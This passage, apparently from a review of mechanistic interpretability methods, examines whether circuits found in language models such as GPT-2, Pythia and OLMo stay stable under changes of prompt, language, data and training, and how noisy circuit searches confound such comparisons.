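After full fine-tuning, though, nearly every component will give at least slightly different outputs. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is therefore false if it means that most components stay exactly the same, and we can test it only after defining how large a difference counts as a shift.

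### Triangulation

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to apply ICP's idea to circuits. Its environments are versions of a prompt that keep the meaning but change the language, script or style. The rule accepts or rejects candidate circuits found by an automatic search.

Long's worked example is translation into French, where the model may have to choose a masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive form. The score is the log-odds of an inclusive word such as "iel" against the gendered alternatives, at the first position where the French sentence marks gender. Translating the source sentence from English into German gives a new environment, but changing "he" to "she" doesn't, because the person's gender is part of the meaning the translation should preserve.

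A circuit faces four kinds of test:

| Test | Intervention | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit | The score falls by at least $\tau_N$ |
| Sufficiency | Patch in the circuit's activations from a prompt with a different meaning | The score moves in the predicted direction by at least $\tau_S$ |
| Stability | Patch in its activations from a prompt with the same meaning in another language | The score changes by at most $\epsilon$ |
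| Surface cues | Patch only components that track, say, which language the prompt is in | The score changes by at most $\epsilon$ |

The sufficiency test also requires the new activations to lie within a distance $\delta$ of the ones they replace. This guards against effects that arise only because the patch put the model in a state it would not normally reach.

The triangulation score is the proportion of sampled interventions that give the required result. Long accepts a circuit if this proportion reaches a threshold $\eta$ both overall and in each environment. To set $\eta$, the researcher runs the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and picks a threshold that few of them reach.

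The heads involved can differ between languages. Long tests a family of circuits, one per environment, together with learned maps that translate the activations of one circuit into the coordinates of another. The rule therefore tests whether the roles persist, and it could in principle compare checkpoints as well as languages.

One weakness is that the score averages all four kinds of test. If a tenth of the interventions concern surface cues and $\eta$ is 0.85, a circuit that fails all of them but passes the rest scores 0.9, and the rule accepts it. A separate threshold for each kind of test would prevent this. Long acknowledges that several redundant circuits may all pass, and that badly constructed variants can lead to the wrong verdict in either direction.

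A workshop abstract of the proposal, *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also requires the observational test, but the formal rule in the paper uses only interventions. Long specifies the models, datasets and rival methods for a comparison and lists the expected outcomes, but reports no results, so nobody knows yet how many circuits that look good in one language would fail the rule.

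### A wrong cause that passes every check

Even a test with interventions can identify the wrong cause if the inputs are too alike. For example, a network could have two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each either 0 or 1. A hidden unit $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$. Another hidden unit, $X_4$, copies $X_2$ but doesn't feed into anything, so only $X_1$ causes the output.

Now suppose a researcher examines only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), and describes the network as a chain in which $X_2$ determines $X_3$ and $X_3$ determines $X_5$. Causal abstraction, a standard way to judge such descriptions, asks whether interventions in the description have the same results as the matching interventions in the network. Here they do:

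| Input $(X_1, X_2)$ | Intervention | Description predicts $(X_2, X_3, X_5)$ | Network gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (1,1) | none | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| (0,0) | set $X_3$ to 1 | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,1) | set $X_3$ to 0 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| (1,0) | none | (0,0,0) | (0,1,1) |

The description passes every check on the two inputs that the researcher looked at and fails on (1,0).

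One could defend the description by adding the condition that $X_1 = X_2$. Its predictions would then be right wherever the condition holds, but it would still be wrong about which wire controls the output, so an engineer could not change the output by editing $X_2$.

ICP gives a more cautious result in this case. If the environments contain different proportions of (0,0) and (1,1), $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$ both pass, so their intersection is empty and ICP identifies no cause. Adding more environments made of the same two inputs would not change this. The researcher needs at least one environment with inputs where $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ.

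Real prompts can have the same defect. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is both the repeated name and the giver. If the repeated name is the giver in every prompt, we can't tell from the model's answers which of the two facts it relies on.

### Effects that change while the wiring does not

The interventional test has its own difficulty, because the effect of patching a component depends on what the rest of the model is doing at the time, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

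Researchers patch activations in two directions. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt and replace one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. In denoising, they run it on the corrupted prompt and insert the clean value. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the score is the larger of two outputs, $a$ and $b$, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising $a$ has no effect because $b$ is still 1, but denoising $a$ raises the score from 0 to 1. If the score is instead the product $ab$, noising $a$ lowers it from 1 to 0, but denoising $a$ has no effect because $b$ is still 0.

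Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the noising effect and the denoising effect the interaction. They prove that if the later computation is smooth enough,

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ measures the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction disappears if the later layers simply add up what they receive. In a transformer they usually don't, and the residual stream guarantees that every component has a bypass.

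In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, the interaction can be nearly as large as the effect. On 1,000 pairs of prompts, denoising the name mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest denoising effect of any head, while noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. Denoising the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads had almost no effect, but noising them had a clear one, because their outputs matter only when other heads can use them.

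The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the sentences by swapping the two names, the two methods' rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

All this happens without any change to the model's weights. A head's effect can also change when researchers disable other heads. After they ablated the name movers, backup head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while head 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Fine-tuning that weakened only the name movers might well do something similar. An interventional test would then show that head 11.2 had reversed its role, although its own weights had not changed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, so how often this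 happens in practice is unknown.

Patching in both directions in each environment is more informative than discarding the interaction and keeping only the denoising effect, which would drop nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. If the interaction has changed, the researcher has reason to look for the cause elsewhere in the model before concluding that the component itself has changed.

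Comparisons between environments also have to hold the intervention fixed. Asiaee treats every patching score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and points out that changing either one changes the claim. An explanation that holds up when researchers swap a tenth of its variables between runs may fail when they swap half. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies strongly from one input to the next, and the average can hide this variation even when both distributions are fixed.

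### Saying in advance what should transfer

Invariance tests look for what has stayed the same. Transportability theory starts from assumptions about what has stayed the same, and works out which causal findings then carry over to a new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce it with a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older, and nobody has run a trial there. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the effect in New York is

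$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $do(x)$ means that the researcher sets the treatment to $x$, $z$ is age, and the asterisk marks quantities for New York. The formula reweights the Los Angeles results by New York's ages.

Whether this is legitimate depends on where the two cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim record possible differences in a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with extra nodes called S-nodes. An S-node points to each variable whose mechanism or noise might differ between the settings. In the example, an S-node points to age and none points to the outcome. The missing arrow represents the key assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

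The formula can fail if $z$ is only a stand-in for the variable that changes the treatment's effect. Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers acquire those skills younger. New Yorkers and Angelenos with equal skills would then differ in age, so they might respond differently to the treatment.

For a network with fixed weights, a change of prompts puts an S-node only on the prompt. Suppose ablating a head lowers the score by 2.0 on short prompts and by 0.5 on long ones. In the laboratory, 80% of the prompts are short, so the average effect is 1.7. If only 30% of the prompts in deployment are short, the formula predicts an average of 0.95. This prediction is sound if length captures everything about the prompts that alters the head's effect, but it may be wrong if the effect depends on topic and length was merely correlated with topic in the laboratory.

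Fine-tuning adds an S-node to every component it changes. If an adapter alters only the last three layers, findings about what earlier layers compute carry over on the same prompts. Findings about an early head's effect on the score don't, because that effect passes through the altered layers. If every component has an S-node, no finding carries over.

Repeating an experiment is much easier with a model than with a city, since the researcher can usually rerun the ablation. The theory is most useful for cases that nobody can test yet, such as prompts that users haven't written or a future version of the model.

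Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers should state conditions of this kind. They want papers to specify what quantity each claim concerns, what interventions it covers and which rival explanations the evidence leaves open, so that readers can tell when the claim should transfer. For example, they ask whether a steering vector that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts would work on other prompts or other models. They say the field has largely not adopted the tools for answering such questions.

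They audited 186 claims in 50 papers to see how far the papers overstate their evidence. They ranked both the method and the wording of each claim on three levels: association, intervention, and counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case. Probing supports only claims of association and patching supports claims about interventions, but verbs such as "encodes" count as counterfactual claims. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported. Leaving out claims that counted as overstated only because of conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowered the figure to 47.0%.

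These figures are rough. A language model did the initial annotation, and when seven models classified the same claims, their agreement on the gap between wording and method was only 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The audit also measures only wording, not how many findings would survive a change of prompts or weights. Joshi and colleagues stress that it isn't evidence that the findings are unreliable.

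Some researchers think this demands too much. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that interpretability research should choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress toward real goals, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. On this view, a monitor succeeds if it catches harmful requests in good tests, whether or not anyone has identified the underlying cause.

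Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed under distribution shift. They are right that we need some reason to expect a proxy result to carry over, but testing on several very different proxies can provide one, as a causal analysis can. They also concede that their framework's ability to predict failures in advance is still untested. The pragmatic standard may be enough for a monitor that its owners re-test on realistic prompts after each update. It gives weaker support for using an explanation to predict untested behaviour.

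### Has anyone run ICP on a circuit?

No published study appears to have applied the invariance test inside a network. Long cites ICP as an inspiration but uses a different test. The closest work is *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), which uses data from several environments to recover hidden causal variables and applies the method to the output of language models. It doesn't test whether a known circuit still explains a behaviour.

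The evidence on persistence therefore comes from simpler checks. Researchers find a circuit in one setting and measure its faithfulness in another, or search for a circuit in each setting and count the connections the circuits share. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did both for variants of a single task. A circuit found on one variant could have low faithfulness on another and share few connections with the circuit found there. The paper takes this as evidence that a model may use several mechanisms for one task, which existing search methods can merge into a single circuit.

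These checks are easier to run than ICP, but they don't distinguish a changed mechanism from an unreliable search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and that no earlier method guaranteed a stable circuit under small changes to the data. Two searches on the same unchanged model can therefore return different circuits.

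## How much of the apparent change is measurement noise?

Two searches on the same unchanged model can return different circuits, so a difference between the circuits found before and after fine-tuning need not mean that the mechanism changed. If those two circuits share only half their components, but circuits from repeated searches on the original model also share only half, we would expect the same overlap if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Researchers therefore need to measure how much circuits from repeated searches on one unchanged model overlap before they can claim that training or new data changed a circuit.

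### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of members two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Suppose two searches on GPT-2 small each return 20 of its 144 heads, and 12 heads appear in both. Together the circuits contain 28 different heads, so the index is 12/28, or 0.43, although each circuit shares 60% of its heads with the other.

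Two circuits chosen at random from $n$ components, with $a$ and $b$ members, would still share about $ab/n$ of them. Two random sets of 20 heads would share about 2.8 and have an index of about 0.07, so 0.43 is far above chance. Two random sets of 72 heads would share about 36 and have an index of 0.33, so 0.43 would be unimpressive for circuits of that size.

Differences in circuit size also limit the index. A 10-head circuit that lies inside a 20-head one scores only 0.5. If fine-tuning makes the second search return a larger circuit, the index can fall even if that circuit includes every original head.

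### Repeated searches on the same model

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary when the model stays the same. They looked for circuits made of edges, the connections between components. They first scored each edge exactly, by patching in its activation from a corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean.

Scoring edges exactly is slow, so most searches use an approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient that estimates how sensitive the output is to that activation. The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean. A search averages these noisy scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring edges, so a small change in an average can add an edge to the circuit or remove one.

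To find the circuits, the team used EAP-IG, a more accurate variant that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. They varied the data in three ways and compared the resulting circuits.

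| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset (bootstrap) | 0.561 |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

A bootstrap sample draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Oddly, this resampling changed the circuits more than new data did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the searches are sensitive to sampling noise, but the bootstrap circuits were also worse. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Part of the instability may therefore come from searches that failed to find a good circuit.

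The averages also hide large differences between models. On IOI, bootstrap overlap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 for the instruction-tuned version. An overlap of 0.35 between the two Llama models would therefore be no evidence that instruction tuning had changed the circuit.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In one comparison on the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two runs of EAP-IG that differed in how they averaged scores and what they patched in found circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges, but the two circuits disagreed with the full model on similar shares of prompts, 19% and 20%.

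This variation was limited to a fairly small pool of edges. The team found 330 circuits for the date task in GPT-2 small under varied settings, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight model-task combinations for which they list bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this threshold.

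### Several circuits for one behaviour

Repeated searches could disagree because each is a noisy measurement of a single circuit. They could also disagree because many different sets of edges perform the task equally well, in which case more data would not make the searches converge.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such alternatives. They searched GPT-2 for a set of edges that performs IOI when every other edge is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 46 edges, or 1.9%, for two random circuits of these sizes. On eight other benchmarks, the same method found pairs of circuits with overlaps between 5.1%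 and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

The search finds different circuits from run to run even without the penalty. Chen and colleagues ran it 20 times without the penalty, each time from a different random starting point. The average circuit had 987 edges and was 99.95% accurate, but only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. They also tested ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time, and varied the order in which it considers the heads within a layer. That order is arbitrary, but changing it changed which edges remained.

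The results are better evidence that most of a circuit is replaceable than that all of it is. The paper takes the small intersection as evidence that the circuits have no common core, but 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, so 20 common edges is far more than expected by chance. In the runs with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and a circuit of only those 11 was over 90% accurate.

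Chen and colleagues reduced the common part further, to three edges that run from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Alone, these edges were 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they no longer found a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they did find good ones for each of the two main sentence patterns separately.

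In Wang and colleagues' original circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a head that makes the right answer less likely in the full model. In the three-edge circuit, the same head helps produce the right answer. A set of edges can therefore solve a task in isolation without working as it does inside the whole model. The search had tens of thousands of edges to choose from, so some of the alternative circuits may be solutions it assembled rather than ones the model normally uses.

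### Exchanging circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from different input data for the same task still work when swapped. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce D. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models, and added a mixed control condition. Using ACDC, they extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 circuits in total.

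In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by only 0.385, barely more than the average of 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Someone who had run one search per band would have seen only the low overlap between bands, and might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain carried over to other bands |
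|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The gap between the two overlaps is small but statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency influenced which edges the search selected. To test whether this mattered, Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If the added edges served that band specifically, they should have improved accuracy mainly there. In Pythia-1.4b they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two gains.

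Circuits from repeated searches within a band were interchangeable too. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches for a band. But when the team tested a circuit on data from another search in the same band, its accuracy averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own data.

Circuits transferred less evenly between bands. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Their explanation is plausible because when they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

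To test whether this procedure could detect a real difference in mechanism, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorised. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different rules by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a clean separation, although mechanisms in a pretrained model may be harder to tell apart.

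An exchange can also be too easy to pass. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, doing this instead of keeping only the selected edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.85. Under the looser rule, almost any circuit that includes the right components may appear to work.

### High overlap between unrelated tasks

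The amount of overlap between two mechanisms doesn't prove whether they are the same or different. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a school science exam.

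For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's components by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that made the cut on at least half the prompts. They did this once with heads and whole MLP layers as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. They also compared two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient. They then measured three things:

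- **Reuse** is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. High reuse means that the circuit is consistent from prompt to prompt.
- **Necessity** compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types. It is the difference in the accuracy that remains, divided by the full model's accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is how much accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

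| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task. When EAP-IG was used to find the circuits, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits. On IOI, ablating the features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that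 the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary from prompt to prompt.

Circuits of heads and MLPs depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A researcher who used one method before fine-tuning and the other afterwards could easily mistake the change of method for a change in the model.

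The high overlap between tasks comes largely from MLP layers. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLPs, and almost all of the roughly 24 components in each EAP-IG circuit were MLPs. Any two sets of 24 chosen from 26 have an overlap of at least 0.85, whereas two random sets of 24 from all 234 components would average about 0.05. A chance baseline should therefore match the types of component as well as the number. In one of the two Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical, even though the tasks clearly require different computations.

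If ablating the old circuit still ruins the task in the fine-tuned model, the mechanism may have survived, or the circuit may consist of components that every task needs. Ablating an unrelated task's circuit as a control would help distinguish the two. Some components do mainly affect one task. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

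### A circuit that seems to lose its importance

Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with 272 heads and MLPs, through ten checkpoints of its pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight checkpoints came from the main stage and two came after annealing, a final stage in which developers lower the learning rate and train on a smaller, curated dataset, here about 51 billion tokens.

At each checkpoint they kept the components that ranked near the top on at least 95% of prompts. With the cutoff set at the top 30%, the IOI circuit's necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 9% to 13% after annealing. A relatively short stage of further training appears to have moved the task to other components.

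Necessity depends on the random control as well as on the circuit. If a model is always right, a random ablation leaves it 90% accurate and ablating the circuit leaves it 30% accurate, then necessity is 60%. If annealing makes the model more fragile, so that a random ablation leaves it only 40% accurate, necessity falls to 10% even though ablating the circuit still leaves it 30% accurate. This concern is realistic because removing a handful of random components already lowers OLMo-2-1B's accuracy substantially. On the colour questions after annealing, ablating the circuit cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, but random ablation also cut it to 38–63%.

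The circuit may also have changed. When only the top 10% of components counted, reuse on IOI was 19% to 26% during most of the main stage and fell to 7% after annealing. If the larger circuit also lost components, ablating it would do less damage. The model may also have gained backup components, which would be a real change in the mechanism. Separating these explanations would require ablating the main-stage circuit in the annealed model and reporting the damage from the random control separately.

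For most of the other tasks, even the direction of change is hard to interpret. Guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives 25% accuracy, and OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on the easy science questions rose from 27% before annealing to 60% after it. An ablation can't lower accuracy much when the model is already close to guessing, so low necessity before annealing and a later rise may both reflect the model's accuracy rather than the circuit's importance. Accuracy on addition, the harder science questions and the colour questions also stayed near chance for most of the main stage. Li and Subramani consider IOI the clearest case, though its accuracy also changed considerably during training.

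### From membership to function

Testing whether training changed a circuit therefore requires at least three overlaps: between repeated searches on the old model, between repeated searches on the new one, and between the two models. If all three are around 0.45, the circuits provide no evidence of change. If the first two are 0.45 and the third is 0.25, training has changed which components the search selects. The computation may still be the same, since small changes in the scores can switch the search from one workable set of edges to another.

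Swapping the circuits between models is a stronger test because it measures whether the difference in membership affects performance. The researcher runs the new model with only the edges found in the old one, and the old model with only those found in the new one. The ablation method must stay the same, and the comparison should include circuits from repeated searches on the same model and random circuits of the same size. If the circuits from repeated searches work and the swapped ones fail, the edges that used to be enough no longer are, and search noise can't easily explain that. Comparing membership alone can't establish this, including in studies of circuits before and after fine-tuning.

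A successful exchange is weaker evidence, because the old edges use the new model's weights and might solve the task in a new way. Exchanging activations tests this more directly. In their copying task, Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with the residual stream from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Both prompts in each swap ran on the same weights. If the activations came from a different checkpoint, a failed swap could also mean that the new model represents the same information in different directions.

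## Does a mechanism found on some inputs govern behaviour on others?

If researchers keep the weights fixed and change only the prompts, every component still computes the same function of its inputs. But the model's answer may depend on different components, and a description of the mechanism that fitted the original prompts may be wrong for the new ones.

### Prompts that should defeat the circuit

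The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is usually described as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat both names by inserting "Mary was happy" between an opening clause about John and Mary going to a store and the final "John gave a drink to". Their TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time ("Mary sat on a bench"). If the model discards every repeated name, it has no name left to output. If it discards only the most repeated one, it should wrongly answer "John" on TripleIO prompts.

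They ran the full model and the original 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model got worse but still favoured the right name. On DoubleIO prompts, its logit difference corresponds to a probability of about 89% for "Mary" and 11% for "John". The circuit got only slightly worse on DoubleIO prompts and no worse on TripleIO prompts, so it outperformed the model it was meant to explain.

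This happened because isolating the circuit ablates every connection except those that mattered on the original prompts. "John" was the only repeated name in those prompts, so only the second "John" keeps a path into the duplicate token heads. On a DoubleIO prompt, the second "Mary" should also activate those heads, but the ablation has cut its path. The isolated circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John", suppresses that name and answers "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject.

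The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually still answers correctly.

The isolated circuit thus keeps working because of a side effect of the ablation, which the circuit's description missed. The full model doesn't solve the task this way. A researcher who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would conclude that the mechanism generalises almost perfectly. Faithfulness reveals the problem only if the researcher treats a score far above 1 as a failure.

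Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, plus 10 extra connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, all from the additional mentions of "Mary". The original connections made up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. The extra connections make the circuits worse at the task, because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well, but they also make the circuits more faithful. The new circuits' logit differences of 1.62 and 0.97 are 77% and 79% of the full model's.

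The heads and their roles therefore persist on these prompts, but the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model chooses when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues suspect that head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first, contributes to the choice, but leave the details to later work. The new prompts also closely resemble the old ones, with the same names and the same final clause.

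### The same head with different inputs

A circuit search usually averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Before normalisation, the attention that a head at position $d$ gives to position $s$ depends on the score

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s$$

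where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. Franco and colleagues split $\Omega$ into pairs of directions using singular value decomposition. Each earlier component's output along one of these directions is a candidate signal. They remove the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's connections, and the procedure continues backwards from the components that sent them.

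One study compared circuits across indirect object prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that matched the wording. Random variation between circuits would not sort the prompts by name order or wording, so the clusters are better evidence of a real difference than low overlap alone would be.

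Name mover head 9.9 belongs to both clusters in GPT-2 small but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second, and four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had labels that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text, so the clustering is more trustworthy than the exact wording of the labels.

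Translating a prompt has a similar effect. In mGPT, a multilingual model, English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts use many of the same components, but some of the signals between those components are specific to one language. The circuits differed more between less closely related languages (the correlation with genetic distance was 0.88), but this result rests on only six language pairs.

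Head 9.9 therefore copies the right name in both name orders, but it finds that name by its marking as the second item in only one of them. An engineer who weakened the second-item signal might see no effect when testing on prompts with the other order.

### A circuit that fails before an adverb

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons respond to plural subjects, the head carries this information to the position before the verb, and the other eight neurons, at that position, raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

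To test the circuit, they patched in its activations from the sentence whose subject has the opposite number. Sufficiency measures how far this moves the model's preference towards the other verb form:

$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

Here $G$ is the difference in log-probability between the original sentence's verb form and the other form. $G^b$ is its value on the original sentence, $G^s$ its value on the sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ its value when the circuit's activations are replaced. A score of 100% means that replacing these activations changes $G$ as much as changing the subject does.

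| Sentences | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Original template, with a prepositional phrase | 83% |
| Relative clause in which the noun is the subject | 89% |
| Relative clause in which the noun is the object | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| Original template with a longer phrase before the verb | 88% |
| Original template with an adverb before the verb | 42% |

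The circuit also worked for new subjects and verbs, but adding a single adverb, as in "The key to the cabinet usually", halved its sufficiency. A test of the model's answers would not have detected this change, because the model's average preference for the correct verb form was 3.48 without the adverb and 3.70 with it. Replacing the circuit's activations reduced the preference only to 0.56, whereas changing the subject would have reversed it to −3.87. Most of the information about the subject's number must therefore have reached the verb by another route.

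Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons before the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. They have not tested this, and the head might also carry less information when the last word is an adverb.

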